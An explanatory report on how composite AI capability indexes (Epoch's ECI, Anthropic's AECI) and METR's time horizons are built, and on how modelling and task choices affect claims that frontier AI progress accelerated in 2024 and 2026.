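Du and colleagues' result passes the first test only in part, and the second and fifth have not been applied to it. Baherwani and colleagues' result does best on the fifth test, for very simple abilities. An ability could fail the fifth test because nobody has found its mechanism yet, so the first four are a more practical minimum. Berti and colleagues note that most of the 137 abilities in Wei and colleagues' original list still lack evidence of an internal mechanism.

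## Composite capability indexes and the reported acceleration of 2024

Checking whether AI progress as a whole has sped up means looking for a kink in the trend, which requires a scale that covers several years. The best models usually score close to 100% on an individual benchmark sooner than that. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tries to solve this problem with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from about 40 benchmarks into one score. By this measure, the pace of progress among the best models nearly doubled in 2024.

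### From benchmark scores to capability

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which adapts item response theory. Examiners use this theory to compare students who sat different papers, by placing students and questions on one scale of ability and difficulty. Here AI models take the place of students, and whole benchmarks take the place of questions:

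score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's discrimination, or slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The function σ is an S-shaped curve called the logistic, and reading it backwards turns a score s into a capability:

C = D + ln(s/(1 − s))/α

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. An increase in capability from about 140 to about 150 corresponds to an increase in score from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

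| Rise in score | ECI points on ARC-AGI | ECI points on WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 1.9 | 5.1 |
| 70% to 80% | 2.6 | 6.7 |
| 80% to 90% | 3.9 | 10.1 |
| 90% to 99% | 11.4 | 30.0 |

On either benchmark, going from 90% to 99% counts for about six times as much as going from 50% to 60%. That ratio comes entirely from the assumed curve. If Epoch had used a straight line with the same slope as the middle of the curve, every rise of ten percentage points on ARC-AGI would count for 1.9 points.

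The slopes differ partly because of how benchmark makers choose their questions. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that if all the questions are about equally hard, the score is very sensitive to capability, but only over a narrow range.

Nobody knows C, D or α in advance, so Ho and colleagues estimated them together, choosing the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Those scores cover only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, so the estimated difference in difficulty between an easy benchmark and a hard one depends on the models tested on both. Suppose one such model scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one. If both slopes are 0.2, the model's capability is 10 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the hard one's, so the benchmarks are 20 points apart. If the hard benchmark's slope is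 0.1 instead, they are 30 points apart.

The zero and the size of a point are arbitrary. Epoch sets them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. This choice cannot create a kink, because it stretches the whole scale evenly and leaves the slope ratio (the slope after a breakpoint divided by the slope before it) unchanged. New results can shift old scores, since every update refits everything, but the shifts are usually small. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's score went from 154.0 in a fit with data up to December 2025 to 153.1 in a fit from September 2026.

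### Estimates of the speed-up

Four analyses give slope ratios between 1.7 and 2.2.

| Analysis | Data | Slower rate, per year | Faster rate, per year | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, main result | From 2023 | 0.35 (older units) | 0.69 (older units) | 1.95 |
| Ho and colleagues, longer series | From 2019 | | | About 1.7 |
| Epoch, before and after a breakpoint | December 2021 to December 2025 | 8.3 points | 15.5 points | 1.85 |
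| Epoch, non-reasoning and reasoning models | From March 2023, as of September 2026 | 6 points | 14 points | About 2.2 |

Ho and colleagues had set the threshold for detecting an acceleration at a ratio above 2, so 1.95 was just below it. In their tests on simulated data, the method usually detected a real doubling within two or three months, but when there was no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a positive result would multiply the odds of one by only about 2.6 (1/0.38). Ho and colleagues recommend using it to flag cases for investigation.

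For the third row, Epoch AI took the 17 models that had the highest ECI when they came out and fitted a line with one bend. The best-fitting of 5,000 candidate dates for the bend was 8 April 2024. The 90% interval for the ratio of the slope after the bend to the slope before it runs from 1.3 to 3.1, so the data are compatible with anything from a modest speed-up to a tripling. The bent line scored better than a straight one on AIC, a measure that rewards good fit and penalises extra parameters, with an evidence ratio of 13.5. The usual correction for small samples lowers that ratio to about 4, because the bent line has four parameters and was fitted to only 17 points.

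Progress before the bend averaged 8 points a year but was very uneven. In Epoch's published scores, the record rose from 104 for Gopher in December 2021 to 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023, or about 17 points a year. It then rose less than 1 point before Claude 3 Opus was released in February 2024. An analyst could reasonably describe this as fast progress with a pause in 2023 rather than slow progress that later sped up. The early scores are too uncertain to show which description is better, since Gopher's 90% interval runs from 82 to 110.

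The last row of the table separates reasoning models from non-reasoning models instead of using a breakpoint. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Epoch AI fitted one line to the 10 record-setting non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to the 13 record-setting reasoning models from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. On the day of the o1 releases, the reasoning line is 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, which is about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate. The reasoning line is also steeper, so this version of the acceleration combines a jump with a kink.

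The earlier analysis fitted a continuous bent line, which could represent a jump only as a steeper slope, possibly with an earlier bend. This may be why its 90% interval for the date of the bend ends on 19 August 2024, before any reasoning model was on the market.

But Epoch's scores also suggest that part of the speed-up came before reasoning models. The highest score among non-reasoning models rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then by 11 points over the next year. Leaving out GPT-4 raises the non-reasoning slope from 6.4 to 10.8 points a year and lowers the slope ratio from 2.2 to 1.3. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, using its score from Epoch's longer series, brings the slope back to about 6. The slow start therefore does not depend on one model, but a single straight line fits these models badly because they improved slowly until early 2024 and by about 11 points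 a year after that.

### Epoch's April 2026 test

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the most thorough test of the speed-up so far. It uses four metrics:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's task length at 50% success, known as the time horizon
- an index built from the answers to individual questions on several mathematics benchmarks
- a similar index built from WeirdML alone.

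Epoch selected models in four ways. The first used only models that set a new record, and the second used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the record into a daily series, either by holding it level between releases or by connecting releases with straight lines. The straight-line method prevents a burst of small releases from looking like faster progress.

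Epoch fitted eight curves to each of these 16 datasets. One was a straight line, one was a pair of lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and one was a line with a bend if the data justified it. The other five were smooth curves that could steepen over time, the most extreme being a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. The earlier analysis had compared the bent line only with a straight one.

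Epoch judged the curves by how well they forecast. It fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff, measured the error on later models, then moved the cutoff forward by one observation and repeated the process. The main measure, chosen in advance, was the error over the next six months. Epoch then checked whether dropping any single observation, or any tenth of a daily series, changed which curve came first. If another curve beat the top one in at least 5% of these trials, Epoch added it to the set of best-performing curves.

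On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall. Reasoning models had a one-off gain and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several of the steepening curves also did well, so Epoch says it can't give a precise growth rate. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. Epoch suggests that WeirdML, which allows only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, is unlike the tasks developers have been training for. Epoch also notes that only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, which makes an acceleration hard to detect.

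The result is fairly robust to the choice of trend curve and models. Forecasting tests offer less protection against hindsight, because Epoch chose the candidate curves in 2026. No forecaster in June 2024, where the ECI test begins, would have proposed separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, so the winning curve has an advantage that moving the cutoff does not remove. The good performance of ordinary steepening curves is therefore useful support, since proposing a quadratic did not require knowing about reasoning models.

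Epoch did not vary how the scores were calculated. It kept the ECI's logistic curve and set of benchmarks, and gave every score the same weight regardless of its uncertainty. The mathematics and WeirdML indexes and METR's method also assume a logistic curve. Three of the main sources for the mathematics index, MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME, are also ECI benchmarks. If the logistic curve or the newer benchmarks exaggerate recent progress, three of these metrics could all be wrong in the same way.

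All three metrics that accelerated are also weighted towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models by trial and error. Epoch warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

### Whether every point is the same size

Any test for a kink needs an interval scale, meaning one with constant units. Epoch AI's *FAQ* treats the ECI as one. It says that in theory a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, and a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress.

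Lewis (2026) disputes this in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Benchmark scores can show which of two models is better, but the size of the gap in ECI points comes from the assumed curve. IQ has the same problem, because the difference between 85 and 100 equals the difference between 130 and 145 only by convention.

The objection can be applied to the 2024 kink, where the best models scored about 128 on the ECI. Counting each point below 128 as 1.85 points keeps all models in the same order, but makes the average rate 15.5 points a year on both sides of the kink, which removes it. To fit the same data on this new scale, each benchmark that spans 128 would need a curve that is shallower below that level than above it. Epoch rules this out by giving every benchmark a curve of the same shape.

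Lewis doubts that chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks should all have the same curve shape, and the available scores are not enough to determine whether they do. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve. They did not report whether the acceleration was the same under both.

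Lewis regards the choice between such curves as fairly minor so long as all benchmarks share the same one, because ECI scores have a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' simple rank order. This is weaker support for the acceleration than for the overall trend. Epoch's fit statistics imply that a straight line through its 17 record-setters also has a correlation of about 0.97 with their scores, so two sets of scores can correlate that highly even if only one of them shows an acceleration.

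On the scale of Ho and colleagues' longer series, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is about 1.6 times the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although many users thought the later step was smaller. Ho and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's releases in between made GPT-5 seem less of a leap, or that sparse early data make the GPT-3 score unreliable. Lewis attributes the mismatch to the scale's units, which he says never measured impressiveness.

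The nearly flat year between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus is harder to explain by the choice of scale. Stretching the lower part of the ECI by a factor of 1.85 makes the average rates equal, but it raises that year's gain only from 0.8 points to 1.4. Making 2023 look like 2025 would require stretching a very narrow band around GPT-4's score about twentyfold, which would be hard to defend. The evidence that progress was slower in 2023 than later is therefore better than the evidence for any particular slope ratio, but it still depends on GPT-4's score, whose 90% interval in the September 2026 fit is 121 to 130.

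### Easy tests joined to hard ones

Lewis also proposes a cause for the kink. Reasoning models appeared in 2024, around the same time as many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and other multi-step work. The ECI may therefore have started to measure something different at about the time its growth seemed to speed up.

Suppose that models' knowledge grows at a constant 6 points a year and their reasoning at a constant 14. An index that relies mostly on tests of knowledge until 2024 and on tests of reasoning afterwards will show an acceleration from 6 to 14 points a year. A formula with a single number for capability cannot represent two skills that grow at different rates. An analysis by Greg Burnham of much the same data, cited by Ho and colleagues, suggests that one number is not quite enough. It found a second dimension that separates models that are strong at coding but weak at vision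 and mathematics from the rest. This profile is common among Claude models.

As evidence that the tests changed, Lewis reports that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. Steeper slopes do not exaggerate progress if the fit estimates them correctly. A gain of 10 points in capability raises the log-odds of the score, ln(s/(1 − s)), by 1.0 on a benchmark with a slope of 0.10 and by 1.5 on one with a slope of 0.15. Dividing by the slope gives 10 points in both cases. But if the fit put the second slope at 0.10 as well, the estimated gain would be 15 points.

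There is some reason to suspect an error in this direction. The fit that Lewis examined includes regularisation, a penalty that pulls the estimates towards zero. Without it, the newer benchmarks are about 2 times as steep as the older ones, rather than 1.5 times. If 2 is the right figure, the fit overstates recent gains by a third, and correcting this would cut Epoch's slope ratio from 1.85 to about 1.4. This rough calculation assumes a clean switch from old benchmarks to new ones. The slopes are also noisier without regularisation, and Epoch now estimates the ECI with a Bayesian method instead.

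Lewis calls the evidence "far from conclusive". A correct fit would also produce steeper slopes for the newer benchmarks if they were more discriminating. Alternatively, the slopes for older benchmarks may be too shallow, because most of the tested models are recent and score near the ceiling on those benchmarks. Lewis also chose the 2024 dividing line by hand and had to look up some of the release dates.

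WeirdML shows no acceleration, which is consistent with both Lewis's explanation and Epoch's. Lewis would expect this because a single benchmark has no join between old and new tests, while Epoch's explanation is that developers have not trained for such tasks. The mathematics index doesn't settle the question either. Its oldest component, MATH Level 5, has a slope 30 to 40% lower than the newer ones. Lewis thinks the index's kink looks smaller than the ECI's, but admits this may be wishful thinking.

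### The same bend in time horizons

Epoch presents METR's data as independent support, reporting that progress accelerated by 40% in October 2024. Lewis replies that METR's task set also joins two different groups, very short software tasks and longer ones. The raw share of tasks that models complete starts to rise faster at about 25%, which is roughly where the short tasks end and the longer ones begin.

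The longer tasks could well distinguish more sharply between models, because they require several correct steps in a row. If accuracy per step rises from 90% to 95%, the log-odds of success rise by 0.75 on a one-step task and by 1.03 on a ten-step task if errors are independent. A method that used the same slope for both would make progress seem 1.4 times as fast once models reached the longer tasks. This matches the 40%, but the choice of ten steps is arbitrary, and with five the factor would be about 1.2.

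The timing fits less well. If the join caused the acceleration, progress should have sped up when GPT-4 arrived. In the METR results that Epoch published with its 2024 breakpoint, GPT-4 completed 36% of the tasks in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus completed 38% in February 2024. Both were already past 25%, where the join was expected to fall, yet progress between them was very slow, as it was on the ECI. METR has since revised its tasks, so the join may fall at a different percentage in these results. The join may have exaggerated the acceleration, but it does not seem to explain the slow progress before it.

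Readers of the essay mostly accepted the general objection, and one commented that nearly everyone who works on these metrics agrees with it. Another argued that the ECI and time horizons express the same thing in different units, so a linear trend in one is exponential in the other. Epoch partly concedes this in its *FAQ*, which says that a gain of 5 ECI points had roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon and that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI units. The *FAQ* doesn't address the possibility that the same artifact bends both trends. An earlier forum post, *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem*, argues that combining many benchmarks may not cancel out their distortions, because 20 benchmarks with the same trend may amount to about three independent pieces of evidence.

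Ho and colleagues have done part of the work needed to test Lewis's explanation. They refitted the index 100 times on random subsets of benchmarks, and in 95% of the fits annual growth was between 0.43 and 0.64 of their older units. But random subsets have much the same mix of old and new benchmarks as the full set, and the check measured the overall growth rate rather than the slope ratio. A better test would fit the index using only benchmarks that are older than the models they score, or only benchmarks with similar slopes, and report the slope ratio each time. The same test would be just as relevant to the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index.

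Another option is to convert scores on a single benchmark that has not changed since 2023 to log-odds and look for the bend there, since joining different benchmarks could not have caused it. Lewis did not refit the index on subsets, reasoning that thinner data might hide a real acceleration, but guessed in reply to a reader that using only older benchmarks would weaken the speed-up only slightly.

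## How modelling choices move METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon expresses capability in hours of human work, which are easier to picture than ECI points because those have no meaning outside the index. But the number still comes from a statistical model that METR could reasonably have built in other ways.

### From task results to a horizon

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, released in January 2026, contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes longer than 30 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the results become a time horizon:

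1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed.
2. An AI model attempts each task several times, and software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The horizon is the length at which the curve passes a chosen success rate, usually 50%.

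METR uses an expert's estimate for tasks where it has no reliable human completion time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the share of such tasks at 29%.

The curve is the same logistic function σ that Epoch uses for the ECI, applied here to the logarithm of task length:

chance of success = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is a slope that determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates h and β separately for each model. Solving for the length at which the chance of success equals p gives

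horizon at success rate p = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At a 50% success rate the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is h. At 80% the bracket equals 1/4, so a model with a slope of 1 has an 80% horizon a quarter as long as its 50% horizon. With a slope of 0.5, it is a sixteenth as long.

### The gap between two models at 50% and at 80%

Two models' time horizons can be further apart at one success rate than at another because their slopes differ. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, lists METR's figures for GPT-5 and o3, an earlier OpenAI model. The slopes in the last column follow from the formula.

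| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Implied slope β |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.91 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.81 |
| GPT-5's lead | 49% | 25% | |

If horizons double every seven months, as in METR's long-run estimate, GPT-5's lead equals four months of progress at a 50% success rate and just over two months at 80%. The choice of success rate can also change the ranking. Grok 4 had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes, well ahead of o3's, but o3 and Claude 4 Opus held the previous record at 80%.

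METR calculates the 80% horizon from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon. Thomas Kwa of METR explained in January 2026 that such a curve cannot fit the easy and hard ends of the task suite separately. Improving on very hard tasks can therefore flatten a model's curve and so shorten its 80% horizon.

### METR's sensitivity analysis of March 2026

Alexander Barry's March 2026 note for METR is the fullest published test of these choices. It followed the discovery that METR's software had mistakenly included a penalty on steep slopes (regularisation), which made every curve slightly too shallow. This tended to raise the 50% horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones, so it probably also made progress look a little faster than it was. Removing the penalty reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

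Barry then tried 11 other ways of relating success to task length. One gave every model's curve the same slope. Another multiplied the predicted chance of success by 0.995, since even a good model sometimes fails a trivial task. Others used curves of a different shape, or averaged the results of tasks of similar length. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives cut 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%.

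Claude Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive model because its horizon was closest to the end of the suite.

| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard fit | 11 h 59 min |
| Same slope for every model | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the correction | 5 h 20 min |
| Private tasks only, with the correction and the 0.995 factor | 5 h 9 min |

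The effect of correcting for errors in task lengths is the least certain of these. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human times are within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. With errors this large, the lengths of the tasks that look longest are probably overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Barry added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The true effect could be anywhere from nothing to a 60% reduction. A cruder remedy, counting every task longer than 8 hours as 8 hours, cut recent 50% horizons by 10 to 15%.

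Barry concludes that reasonable choices generally stay within METR's confidence intervals. Each change in the table does so on its own, but the combination in the last row falls just below the interval for Opus 4.6, which Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives as 5.3 to 66 hours. METR calculates the intervals by resampling its tasks and attempts, so they show how much the estimate might change with another set of tasks, not with other modelling choices. Most of Barry's alternatives lower the 50% horizon, so even a wide interval may be centred too high.

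Barry tested how well each approach predicted results on task families left out of the fit, and the shared slope did best. Nguyen and Fithian later confirmed that it beats METR's original method on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. With a shared slope, the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same for every model, so GPT-5's horizon would exceed o3's by the same factor at both success rates.

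### Why better results on short tasks can shorten the horizon

Barry also gave Opus 4.6 credit for succeeding on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This could only improve its record, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. The published horizons imply roughly these two curves:

| Task length | Actual results (h = 12 hours, β ≈ 0.6) | All short tasks counted as successes (h = 9 hours, β ≈ 0.95) |
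|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 89% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 68% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 28% |

The steeper curve predicts one failure in about 400 attempts at a one-minute task, and the flatter one predicts about one in 50. Opus 4.6 did occasionally fail tasks that should have been very easy. METR fits the curve that makes the observed results most likely, and a few failures that a curve predicts to be nearly impossible make it a much worse fit. The best fit is therefore a flatter curve, which predicts less success on short tasks but more on long ones, and so crosses 50% at a longer task length. The suite has few very long tasks, so there is little data to limit how high the curve is at that end.

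When Barry altered the data to improve models' performance, only Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell substantially. A measure of capability should not fall when performance improves, so this result exposes a fault in the standard curve for models whose horizons are close to the length of the suite's longest tasks. Because the experiment alters the data, its results are not alternative estimates of the models' horizons.

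### The choice of tasks

Barry considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of statistical model. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Leaving out the public tasks changed most models' 50% horizons by 5 to 10%, but cut Opus 4.6's by 40%. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench. On four of its tasks, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of attempts, and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%.

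Whether Opus 4.6 was a jump depends largely on those few tasks. In January 2026, when Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and reached 12 hours, 2.4 times as long, and Cotra decided that the forecast had been much too conservative. On private tasks alone, Opus 4.6's horizon was probably between 1.3 and 1.6 times that of Opus 4.5. Doubling every four months would multiply the horizon by 1.5 over the same period, so Opus 4.6 was roughly on trend on those tasks.

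Neither version is clearly right. Excluding public tasks guards against models that have seen the answers, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. Simple checks also found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised RE-Bench, and the model did well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere. The private-only figure may therefore leave out a real but fairly narrow gain.

Moving to the 1.1 suite had larger effects. According to METR (2026), it lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. The ratio of GPT-5's estimate to GPT-4's therefore became 2.4 or 3.6 times as large, depending on the version of GPT-4, while the ratio of Opus 4.5's estimate to GPT-5's fell from about 2.1 to 1.5. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raised the implied growth from about 10-fold a year to 17-fold.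 METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and so a slightly different underlying trend.

Changes to the human times matter less for the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that these changes moved the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Taking failed human attempts into account raised horizons by 28 to 47%. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon but does not change the growth rate. An error confined to long tasks would be more serious, and Kwa notes that most of the longer tasks have no human times. If METR has misjudged their length, it may also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

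### Whether every doubling is equally hard

METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time the task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from the results of 26 AI models. Difficulty rose fairly steadily except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was almost flat. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

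Their statistical models predicted held-out results better than the shared-slope version on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from AI models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era.

If difficulty is nearly flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, a small gain in ability makes a large difference to the horizon. The horizons of a steadily improving series of models would then rise quickly from 2 minutes to 30 and slow down again afterwards, and an accurate plot would show a jump in time horizons with no matching jump in ability. METR's straight line smooths this out. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability estimates to fit METR's chart, the estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability even where it is a poor estimate of the time horizon.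 Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that tasks longer than those in the suite will follow a straight line either.

### Rival growth curves and two meanings of 80%

The growth curve is another choice. In early 2026, an outside analyst refitted METR's results with a Bayesian item response model and tried four curves for progress over time: METR's exponential, two that grew faster, and one that levelled off. All four fitted the data about equally well, with an average Brier score of 0.067, but their forecasts differed enormously.

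METR staff replied that the data go back to 2019 and that the other curves would probably fit the early years badly. The analyst added the older models and found that the four curves were still hard to tell apart, though none fit a visible kink in the data well. On its methods page, METR also argues against curves that level off because growth has shown no sign of slowing and tiny changes in the data would move the predicted plateau a long way. This is a good reason to distrust any particular plateau, including the one that *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* forecasts, but it is little evidence about whether a plateau will come.

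The same analyst pointed out that "80% success" can refer either to a task of typical difficulty for its length or to a task picked at random from all those of that length. Suppose a model solves half of all one-hour tasks 95% of the time and the other half 45% of the time. Its success rate would be 80% on a task midway between the two groups in difficulty, on the logistic scale, but 70% on a randomly chosen task.

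In the reanalysis, the two definitions agreed at 50% success but differed by a factor of ten or more at 80%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's typical horizon at 80% was 21 minutes and its random-task horizon was 0.8 minutes, while METR had published about 15. The analyst first took METR's figure to be a typical horizon. METR staff replied that it is closer to a random-task horizon, because METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task, so the spread in difficulty makes the slope shallower without any explicit adjustment. The analyst accepted that METR's figure was not a typical horizon, but doubted that it was a random-task horizon either.

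A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model, which gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI systems. The statistician suspected that the outside figure was so low because the analysis treated guessed task lengths like measured ones, which makes difficulty look more varied than it is. Someone deciding whether to give an AI an unfamiliar task needs the random-task figure, but estimates of it still vary widely.

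### Comparing models with people

METR's professionals also failed many of the tasks. A second outside analyst used their success rates as the standard and defined a model's horizon as the length up to which it is more reliable than they are. For models and people alike, METR's curve has the form

log-odds of success = a − b log₂ t

where t is in minutes. The two curves cross where

log₂ t = (a_model − a_human)/(b_model − b_human)

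For people, a is 2.55 and b is 0.39. For GPT-5, they are 4.1 and 0.58. The right-hand side is then about 8, and 2^8 minutes is a little over four hours (269 minutes with unrounded figures). At the usual 50% mark, GPT-5's horizon was already longer than the human horizon, at 137 minutes compared with 98.

Claude Opus 4.5 had almost the same slope as the people, so the formula divided by a number close to zero. The table gives the horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under two assumptions about human performance.

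| | METR's human results (22% success at 16 hours) | Stronger human results (50% success at 16 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 440 minutes | 39 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 444 billion minutes | 36 minutes |

Under the first assumption, Opus 4.5 is a billion times ahead, and under the second it is slightly behind. The result is also very sensitive to small errors in the slopes. If the slopes differ by 0.02, widening the gap to 0.03 with everything else unchanged would reduce the result from 444 billion minutes to about 58 million.

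The definition is defensible. If the question is when AI will match people, it makes sense to compare the two at the same task length, and a fixed 50% mark is hard to justify when people are predicted to succeed only 22% of the time on 16-hour tasks. The human data are less suitable. METR has said that its participants lacked strong incentives, and Kwa adds that they often failed for reasons irrelevant to the task. The analyst chose the hypothetical 50% in the last column to see how much a stronger baseline would matter. It works as a sensitivity check, but 36 minutes is not an estimate of anything METR measured.

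The larger figure fails for another reason. It is about 845,000 years, far beyond the longest task in the suite, which takes 30 hours. The analyst also warned against reading much into it. The data could support the more modest claim that Opus 4.5 was on average more reliable than METR's participants across the task lengths in the suite.

A defensible specification should therefore fit the question and use data suited to it. Analysts should report any result outside the range of the data as "beyond the longest task" instead of giving a number. Tests on held-out tasks can help analysts choose between curves, as they did with the shared slope, but can't settle whether people are the right standard. Some differences between analyses also come from errors rather than legitimate choices. METR's regularisation penalty was a mistake, so analysts need not keep reporting results with it.

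### The suite of November 2026

By May 2026, the best models were becoming too capable for the 1.1 suite to measure well. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November, METR published new results in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and some that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

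Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Results were much weaker on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

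A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, longer than the 89 days METR reported in January for progress since 2024. The difference could come from METR's change of tasks between the two estimates rather than from slower progress. Its previous change of tasks moved the doubling time by 20 days.

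## Dangerous-capability reports: trend breaks and first successes

In April 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Mythos Preview crossed a threshold in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules on catastrophic risk. The threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research, so Anthropic checked whether its models' capabilities had begun to improve faster.

### The slope ratio for Claude Mythos Preview

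Anthropic used the AECI, its own version of the ECI. The index covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. Few tests and models link the internal data to the public data, so AECI scores are not comparable with Epoch's. Anthropic went from scores to a ratio in five steps:

1. For each model, keep only the settings that gave the highest score.
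2. Drop every model that did not beat all earlier Anthropic models.
3. Choose a breakpoint, and fit one straight line before it and another after it.
4. Divide the later slope by the earlier one.
5. Repeat with the breakpoint at each of the last three record-setting models before Mythos Preview.

The resulting ratios run from 1.86 to 4.3. Anthropic's chart gives these slopes for the two latest breakpoints:

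| Breakpoint | AECI points a year before | AECI points a year after | Slope ratio | Models after the breakpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 | 1 |

The earliest breakpoint has three models after it and gives a ratio between these two. Mythos Preview is in the later segment for every breakpoint, and in the bottom row it is the only model in that segment.

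With only one model after the break, the later slope depends heavily on that model's release date. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days later, it estimated that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the earlier trend, which it now put at 13.6 points a year. That lead equals about five months of progress at the earlier rate. Mythos Preview came out 61 days after Opus 4.6, and the earlier trend would have added 2.3 points in that time. If Opus 4.6 was on the trend line, the score therefore rose about 8.1 points, or 48 points a year, for a slope ratio of about 3.6. If Anthropic had announced the same model with the same score a month later, the ratio would have been 2.4, and with a seven-week delay it would have been just under 2.

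Anthropic tested the ratio by removing families of benchmarks and groups of models, and found it relatively stable. It also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break when it came out. It concluded more cautiously that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with changes to the data and method. The direction of the change therefore seems better supported than its size.

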